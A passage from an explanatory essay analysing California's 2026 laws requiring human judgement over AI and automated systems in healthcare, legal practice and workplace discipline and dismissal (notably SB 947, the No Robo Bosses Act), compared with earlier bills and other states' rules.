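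World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* reports that the California Medical Association, which represents 50,000 doctors, objected that earlier versions of the bill would ban AI tools too broadly, and became neutral after the bill's author, Mia Bonta, narrowed the text. Spokespeople for Bonta and for the nurses' union behind the bill could not give the press an example of a tool now in use that the bill would ban. A health workers' union had complained in July that an algorithm at the hospital group Kaiser Permanente recommended levels of mental health care without a licensed clinician's supervision. Kaiser said its clinicians make the decisions.

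Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for following or rejecting software's advice. It would also have stopped the companies that make or install such software from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden it. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom thought that the bill's standard of proof was impractical and that the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge these disputes.

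Without AB 2575, the supplier of a faulty program may blame a nurse who follows it for not overriding it, much as the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones are blamed. If she overrides it too often, her employer may object. European law forbids platforms from punishing staff who override their systems, but AB 1979 contains no similar protection.

### Lawyers and arbitrators

Newsom also signed SB 574, which takes effect on the same day as AB 1979 and covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its central sentence, as quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), is "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence."

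The Act defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law", as Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026) points out. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to draft a contract, reads the draft and changes two clauses has probably only used a tool, but if she sends the draft to the client unread, she has probably delegated. The sentence gives little guidance on cases between these. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* predicted that it would "do little to deter" lawyers from using AI as a tool.

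Other parts of the Act are more exact. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to check AI output and must tell the court when they have used AI for a document they submit. No court paper may contain a citation that a responsible lawyer "has not personally verified", even if it came from a colleague and no computer was involved.

Invented citations prompted this rule. According to Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026), a legislative committee pointed to a lawyer's brief, drafted with ChatGPT, in which 21 of 23 quotations were false, and to a researcher's list of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI-generated errors. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which lawyers filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases and then denied using AI. A federal appeals court sanctioned them for breaking duties that apply no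 matter how a lawyer prepares a brief.

The duty to verify citations is easier to enforce than a duty to exercise judgement, because the opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and has a strong incentive to do so. A patient whose insurer refuses a claim can't check as easily whether the doctor opened the file.

A stricter rule bars arbitrators, the private judges whom parties choose to settle a dispute, from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to a generative AI tool, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Legislation Governing Lawyer AI Use*. The stricter rule makes sense because an arbitrator's decision binds the parties, while a client can reject a lawyer's advice. But the ban applies only to generative AI, so an arbitrator could take a damages figure from an older statistical program without breaking it, even if that program influenced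 the award just as much.

| Rule | Who must decide or act | What the rule asks of that person |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1120: refusing care as unnecessary** | A physician or other competent licensed professional | An individual determination |
| **AB 1979: care informed by AI** | A licensed provider | No express duty to judge; the clinic must preserve the ability |
| **SB 574: legal work** | A lawyer | Checking AI output and verifying every citation in court papers |
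| **SB 574: arbitration** | An arbitrator | Making every part of the decision without delegating to generative AI |

### What a licence adds

A licence gives someone other than the employer power over the decision maker. If the warehouse manager approves dismissals carelessly, only his employer can discipline him, and it may like how quickly he works. A doctor who approves refusals carelessly could lose her licence and be unable to practise for any employer. She therefore has a reason to object if her employer gives her too little time, and she can cite the risk to her licence.

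A licence also makes it easier to identify who is responsible for a decision. Van Terheyden's letter had a medical director's name on it, so he knew whose judgement to question.

But the same medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which took about 40 hours at the average of 1.2 seconds each. The law sets no limit on how many decisions one licensed doctor can make. Medical directors also face much more regular pressure from their employer than from a licensing board. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A board usually depends on complaints, and few patients would think of reporting a doctor they have never met over a $350 bill.

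Requiring a qualified person helps only if that person uses their expertise. A doctor knows far more than a clerk about when a patient needs a blood test, but a doctor who refuses one without opening the file decides no better than a clerk would. Experiments on human review suggest that even experts who examine a case can follow wrong advice. Bonta conceded, while supporting her own bill, that a human in the loop is "not a panacea".

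### Nuclear weapons

The authority to make military decisions comes from an office rather than a licence. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This resembles a rule reserving a decision to humans, but it is a political declaration, so either president's successor could abandon it without breaking a treaty. California's statutes, by contrast, bind doctors and lawyers, and boards and courts can punish those who break them.

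A right to review is useless after a launch, and an attribution rule would only establish whom to blame, so a person has to be able to stop the attack beforehand. That takes more than the authority to refuse. If a president has six minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and everything on the screen comes from the warning software, the president controls the decision but has no independent way to find out whether the missiles exist.

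## 2023 to 2026: American bills against automated firing

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal, such as the worker's race or her taking protected leave. A rule about automated firing therefore has less existing law to support it than in Europe. Even if an employer may not use a computer's output against a worker, it can often still dismiss her based on a manager's general impression.

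Senators Bob Casey and Brian Schatz introduced the federal No Robot Bosses Act in July 2023. It would have barred employers from relying exclusively on automated systems for employment decisions, including hiring, and required them to test those systems for bias. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then, a California legislator had taken up the idea under almost the same name.

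### SB 7 and the veto of 2025

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, in December 2024. Its final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline workers, dismiss them, or deactivate their accounts. An employer that relied *primarily* on the system's output would have needed a person to review that output and any other relevant information, such as personnel files. These rules would have covered independent contractors as well as employees.

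The bill's notice requirements were much broader, applying to software used for almost any decision that materially affected someone's work, including pay, hours, tasks and training. Employers would have had to notify affected workers in writing at least 30 days before first using a system. A shop that used software to schedule 12 people would probably have had to tell all 12 who made the software and what kinds of data it used. Employers would also have had to tell job applicants if they used such a system in hiring.

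Legislators had already weakened the bill by removing workers' rights to appeal against a decision and to sue, according to CSDA's *Governor Newsom Vetoes 123 Bills* (2025), published by an association of local public agencies. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* (2025) reports that the bill then passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it, partly because it treated contractors like employees, which the coalition said would make contractors more expensive for small businesses.

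Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but thought the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses with harmless tools. He also objected to a provision that would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that he also said forthcoming state privacy regulations would partly cover the bill's ban on relying solely on automated systems, and that the state should see how well those regulations worked before passing a new law.

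The objection to the notices is reasonable, because workers who receive many notices about harmless software may stop reading them. The objection about customer ratings is weaker, because SB 7 would still have let a system use ratings alongside other information, such as sales or attendance, as long as the ratings weren't the main input.

### The second bill and its opponents

McNerney introduced a new bill, SB 947, in 2026. It dropped SB 7's requirement to give notice before using the software, but was at first stricter in other ways. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's April analysis, *SB 947* (2026), describes the version of 26 March. That version would have required a person to investigate independently even if software only assisted a decision to discipline or dismiss someone. It would also have let workers sue and banned employers from using software to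 predict workers' behaviour or personality.

*SB 947* (2026), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the unions' case for the bill. The unions cited a survey by the company ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. Of those managers, 20% let it make final decisions without human input, or 12% of all those surveyed. The figure is weak evidence about automated firing, because it would also include managers who let AI decide only raises.

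According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that 90% of the American managers surveyed had at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Two thirds of managers were concerned about the effects on workers, including unclear accountability for wrong decisions.

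The unions also pointed to Amazon warehouses, where they said software had set a pace of work that made people skip bathroom breaks. But having a person check each dismissal does not change the pace. California already had a separate law against quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom.

The business coalition replied that SB 947 would impose heavy compliance costs and expose even the smallest employers to litigation. It also argued that the bill would discourage development of tools that could reduce bias, and complained that McNerney had undone many of the amendments to SB 7. Uber and Lyft joined the opposition. So did associations of hospitals, counties and schools, because the bill also covered public employers.

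The committee called the June version significantly narrower than SB 7. That was true of its notice requirements, but it still covered contractors, restricted predictions about workers' behaviour and required an independent investigation if an employer relied primarily on software.

### What legislators cut

Legislators narrowed the bill again over the summer. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue, changed "worker" to "employee", dropped account deactivations from the bill and replaced a copy of the worker's data with a description of it.

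| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in March 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions needing a human check** | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
| **When the check is required** | If the employer relies primarily on the output | If the output assists the decision | If the employer relies primarily on the output |
| **What the person must do** | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently | Corroborate the decision, possibly from the system's own data |
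| **Independent contractors** | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| **Notice that a system is in use** | To workers and job applicants | None | None |
| **Data the worker can request** | A copy of the last 12 months | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| **Lawsuits by workers** | No | Yes | No |

The Assembly passed the final version by 53 votes to 14 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed by 28 to 10 the next day (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September, the last day he could sign or veto bills before leaving office in January. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which had sponsored the bill, declared victory.

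The cuts matter most to people who work through apps. Unlike the European platform directive, SB 947 doesn't stop an app company from letting software close the accounts of drivers it lawfully classifies as contractors. A driver could argue that he is an employee, because the Act defines "employ" broadly, as to "engage, suffer, or permit to work", but he would have to win that argument before the rest of the Act could help him.

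The final Act might not cover the case that the Senate committee used to explain why the bill was needed. In that case, which the BBC reported in 2018, the entry pass of a worker named Diallo stopped working, and his employer's computers then locked him out one after another. Security staff escorted him from the building, and his manager could not stop them. The company took three weeks to discover that an earlier manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. Diallo returned but was not paid for the three weeks he had missed. He found his colleagues distant and eventually left.

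The Act covers systems that use data analytics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The system that locked Diallo out apparently acted on a missing entry, and doesn't seem to have scored him or recommended anything. If he was an independent contractor, the Act would exclude him for that reason too. A rule requiring a person to make every decision to end someone's work would have suited his case better.

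### What SB 947 requires

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system for disciplinary or termination decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If nobody can corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

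The reviewer may corroborate the decision with personnel files, a supervisor's evaluation, the employee's work, or interviews with witnesses. But the Act also allows the reviewer to use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". This is a large concession to employers, because a reviewer who uses only the system's own records can find a mistake in its calculations but not a fact that the records leave out.

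Some reports are wrong about this. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), for example, states that the human must provide their own evidence. That fairly describes the June version, which required an independent investigation, but not the law that Newsom signed.

An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate, plain-language written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact person and explain that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

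The Act sets no deadline for providing the description and doesn't require the employer to reconsider if the employee finds a mistake in it. The European platform directive, by contrast, lets a driver request a review and requires an answer within two weeks.

Three further prohibitions apply even if a human corroborates the decision. An employer may not use a system to violate employment, safety or civil rights law, to infer an employee's religion or other protected status, or to predict and punish employees' use of their legal rights.

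California's labour commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce the Act. The penalty is $500 per violation. The Act gives employees no right to sue, but the National Law Review (2026) predicts that some will try to do so through the Private Attorneys General Act, a Californian law that lets employees enforce the labour code on behalf of themselves and their colleagues.

The $500 penalty could be enough to make a brief review worthwhile. If a manager costs $40 an hour and needs fifteen minutes to check a file, the check costs $10. An employer that considers only money will do the check if skipping it carries more than a 2% chance of the penalty. But if the commissioner investigates only one dismissal in 1,000, the expected penalty is 50 cents, which is less than the cost of the check.

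The Act covers public and private employers of any size, as CDF Labor Law (2026) notes. A union contract can waive the Act if it says so clearly and protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways. The Act also exempts systems that an employer needs to comply with certain federal requirements on aircraft, space or defence.

Employers must comply with SB 947 from 1 July 2027. *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), a law-firm note in the National Law Review, gives the date as 1 January 2027. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, but SB 947 sets its own later date. An employee whom software selects for dismissal in March 2027 will not be able to rely on the law.

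### The warehouse dismissal under SB 947

Suppose the warehouse is in California and dismisses the woman in August 2027. She would first have to show that the attendance software is an automated decision system. The law firm writing in the National Law Review thinks "attendance analytics" could qualify. The employer would point out that the Act excludes calculators and databases, and that its software only counts absences and compares the total with eight.

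She would answer that the software, unlike a calculator, also recommends whom to dismiss. That seems the better reading, but the rule's simplicity helps the employer. If the software had instead learned from past dismissals, the Act would clearly cover it.

If the Act applies, approving the firing with a ten-second click probably violates it. Even if a court decides that the manager's approval kept the employer from relying solely on the software, the employer still relied primarily on the software's flag, so the manager had to corroborate the decision, which requires more than looking at a name and a button.

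The employer could fix this cheaply by redesigning the screen to show the dates of all nine absences. The manager could then count them in 30 seconds and confirm that the software's output matches the data it used. The employer could truthfully tell the woman that a human corroborated the output, but she would still lose her job, because the leave records are in a separate system that nobody has to open.

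The law firm whose note has the wrong date gives nearly the same example. Software identifies an employee as often absent, a human checks the employee's file and finds protected leave, and the employer may not use the software's result. This good outcome would depend on the reviewer choosing to open the file. The March version's independent investigation would have made it much harder for the reviewer to rely only on the software's data. Michigan's investigators had a similar problem when they relied on the same averaged wages as the computer.

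The woman could argue that the output was "incomplete or misleading" because it left out why she was away. But the Act bars the employer from using the output only if the employer can't corroborate it or the human reviewer has *concluded* that it is misleading, and a reviewer who never asks about leave will not conclude that.

Another part of the Act may help her more. It bars employers from using software to violate employment law, no matter how carefully anyone reviewed the flag. If her dismissal violated the law on protected leave, the employer arguably did this. The same facts would already give her a claim under the leave law, so SB 947 adds only a $500 penalty and another official who can investigate.

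The notice may also help her. She can ask for a description of her data, and if it lists the dates of nine absences, she will recognise three of them as leave. If the employer writes only that the software used "your attendance record for the past year", she will have to argue that this is not a meaningful description. SB 7 would have let her get a copy of the data, which would have shown the dates.

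The Act doesn't say that the dismissal is void or that she must get her job back. While a case is pending, the commissioner can order temporary relief to limit the harm or preserve the existing situation. Such an order might keep a worker in her job during the investigation if she complains quickly enough.

### What turns on "primarily relies"

The Act doesn't define "primarily relies", though the duties to corroborate, to send a notice and to describe the data all depend on it. The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* that an earlier version gave no clear guidance on where relying primarily on a system becomes relying solely on it. The boundary between primary and lesser reliance is at least as important, because an employer below it owes the worker none of these three duties.

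Suppose software ranks 500 employees, and a company wants to lay off 50. Its managers lay off 45 of the 50 lowest-ranked people, but keep the other five and instead lay off five people they consider weaker. The company seems to have relied primarily on the ranking for the 45. But it might produce a form for each of them, on which a manager has ticked boxes for skills, experience and ranking, and claim that the ranking was only one of three factors.

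A court could ask how much weight the managers gave to the ranking, or whether the company would have laid off the same person without it. The two tests can give different answers. For example, a manager might rely only on the ranking to lay off an employee near the bottom, even though the employee would have lost his job anyway because his department was closing.

The second test is also hard to apply in the warehouse example. Nobody would have examined the woman's file without the flag, so in one sense every dismissal that starts with a flag depends on the software. But if a manager then spends an hour reviewing her records and talking to her supervisor, it would be odd to say that he relied primarily on the flag. The Court of Justice of the European Union left a similar uncertainty when it asked whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score.

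Current and former Meta employees are suing the company over a large round of layoffs, according to ITPro. They allege that Meta used AI systems, including some that monitored keystrokes, to score employees and select whom to lay off, and that this disadvantaged people on maternity or disability leave. SB 947 wasn't in force, but a similar case after July 2027 would probably depend on how much managers relied on the scores.

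The Act does make such cases easier to prove. In a case about sole reliance or missing corroboration, once someone shows that a system was used, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the Act. An employer that keeps no records of what its managers considered would struggle to prove either.

The provision appears to contain a drafting mistake. It shifts the burden once a system "was used to make a disciplinary or deactivation decision", but legislators had removed deactivation from the rest of the Act and presumably should have written "termination" here. The same sentence later requires the employer to show that it complied when making the "disciplinary or termination decision". A court will probably read the two phrases as covering the same decisions, but an employer accused of an unlawful dismissal can argue that the burden never shifted.

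The uncertainty can also prevent complaints. An employer that decides it did not rely primarily on its software will send no notice, so the dismissed employee may never learn that software was involved. She would then have no reason to complain, and the commissioner would have no reason to ask for the records. The March version would have required a notice whenever a system assisted a decision, leaving employers much less room to exempt themselves. It would also have required an independent investigation each time, even when the software had contributed only a minor fact.

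### Hiring and other decisions the Act leaves out

SB 947 applies to discipline and termination, and has no special rule for hiring, promotion, pay or the assignment of work. If the warehouse's software rejects 1,900 of 2,000 applications before anyone reads them, the Act doesn't require a person to corroborate the rejections or the employer to tell the applicants. The employer must still obey civil rights law when it uses software.

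The omission is surprising because much of the Assembly committee's evidence about unreliable software concerned hiring. The committee described how Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system after discovering that it excluded women. The system had learned to do so from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. The journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high scores from another hiring tool while reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia article in German.

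SB 7 would not have done much more for applicants. It would only have required employers to tell applicants about their AI system, and an automatic reply to the application would have been enough. Its ban on relying solely on AI covered the same kinds of decision as its human review requirement, and hiring wasn't one of them. The law-firm note that gives the wrong starting date also claims that SB 7 would have prohibited employers from relying primarily on AI for hiring and promotion, which is wrong about hiring.

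Legislators have practical reasons to start with dismissals. An employer may reject hundreds of applicants for each person it dismisses, so reviewing every rejection would cost far more, and losing a job usually does more harm than failing to get one. But an applicant is even less likely to discover a mistake than the woman at the warehouse, who at least knows that she took leave, because rejected applicants rarely know what the software measured.

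The Act's coverage of people who keep their jobs is also unclear, because the Act doesn't define "disciplinary". The Assembly committee described delivery drivers who lost a bonus because cameras in their vans wrongly penalised them when other cars cut them off. An employer could call the lost bonus a matter of pay, but the driver could reasonably call it a punishment. The same dispute could arise if scheduling software cuts an employee from 40 hours a week to four because of a low score.

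Two other laws signed the same day regulate AI and automation at work but don't give anyone a right to a human decision. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance to infer people's emotions, with an exception for safety. SB 951 requires employers to disclose in certain layoff notices that automation is replacing the jobs.

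### Other states and the federal government

Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas also restrict automated tools in important employment decisions, according to the National Law Review, which calls California perhaps the most restrictive state. The best-known of these laws mostly address discrimination. New York City has required independent bias audits of certain hiring and promotion tools since 2023, and employers must tell candidates that they use such a tool. An audit can show that a tool selects too few women, but it doesn't put a person in charge of individual decisions.

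Illinois amended its civil rights law in 2024 to forbid employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, in dismissals as well as hiring, and to require notice of its use. Employers can still let software dismiss someone without human involvement if the outcome isn't discriminatory. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, gave a person harmed by an important automated decision the right to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

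The warehouse worker would struggle to use these laws if the software counted everyone's absences the same way. She might argue that ignoring protected leave tends to harm women or disabled people more, but she would need figures about her colleagues to prove it. The Californian rule has gaps, but it starts from her own file rather than from figures about her colleagues.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them with a comparable employment rule. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so overriding SB 947 would take an act of Congress or a successful legal challenge.

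When Newsom signed SB 947, he said that California had to do much more "in the absence of federal leadership", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026). The day before, Trump had announced a voluntary accord in which large technology companies promised to police their own development of AI. The accord gave no rights to workers fired with the help of those companies' products.
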